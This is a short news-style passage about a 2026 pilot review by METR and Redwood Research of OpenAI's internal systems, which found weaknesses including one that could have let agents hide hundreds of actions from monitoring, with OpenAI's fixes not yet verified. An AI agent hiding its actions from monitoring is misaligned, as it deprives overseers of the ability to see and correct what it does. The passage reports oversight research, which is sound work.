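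Outside review has been limited so far. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, examined OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in 2026 and found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards. The two groups had not verified the fixes when they published their findings on 22 October, three weeks after training resumed, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).
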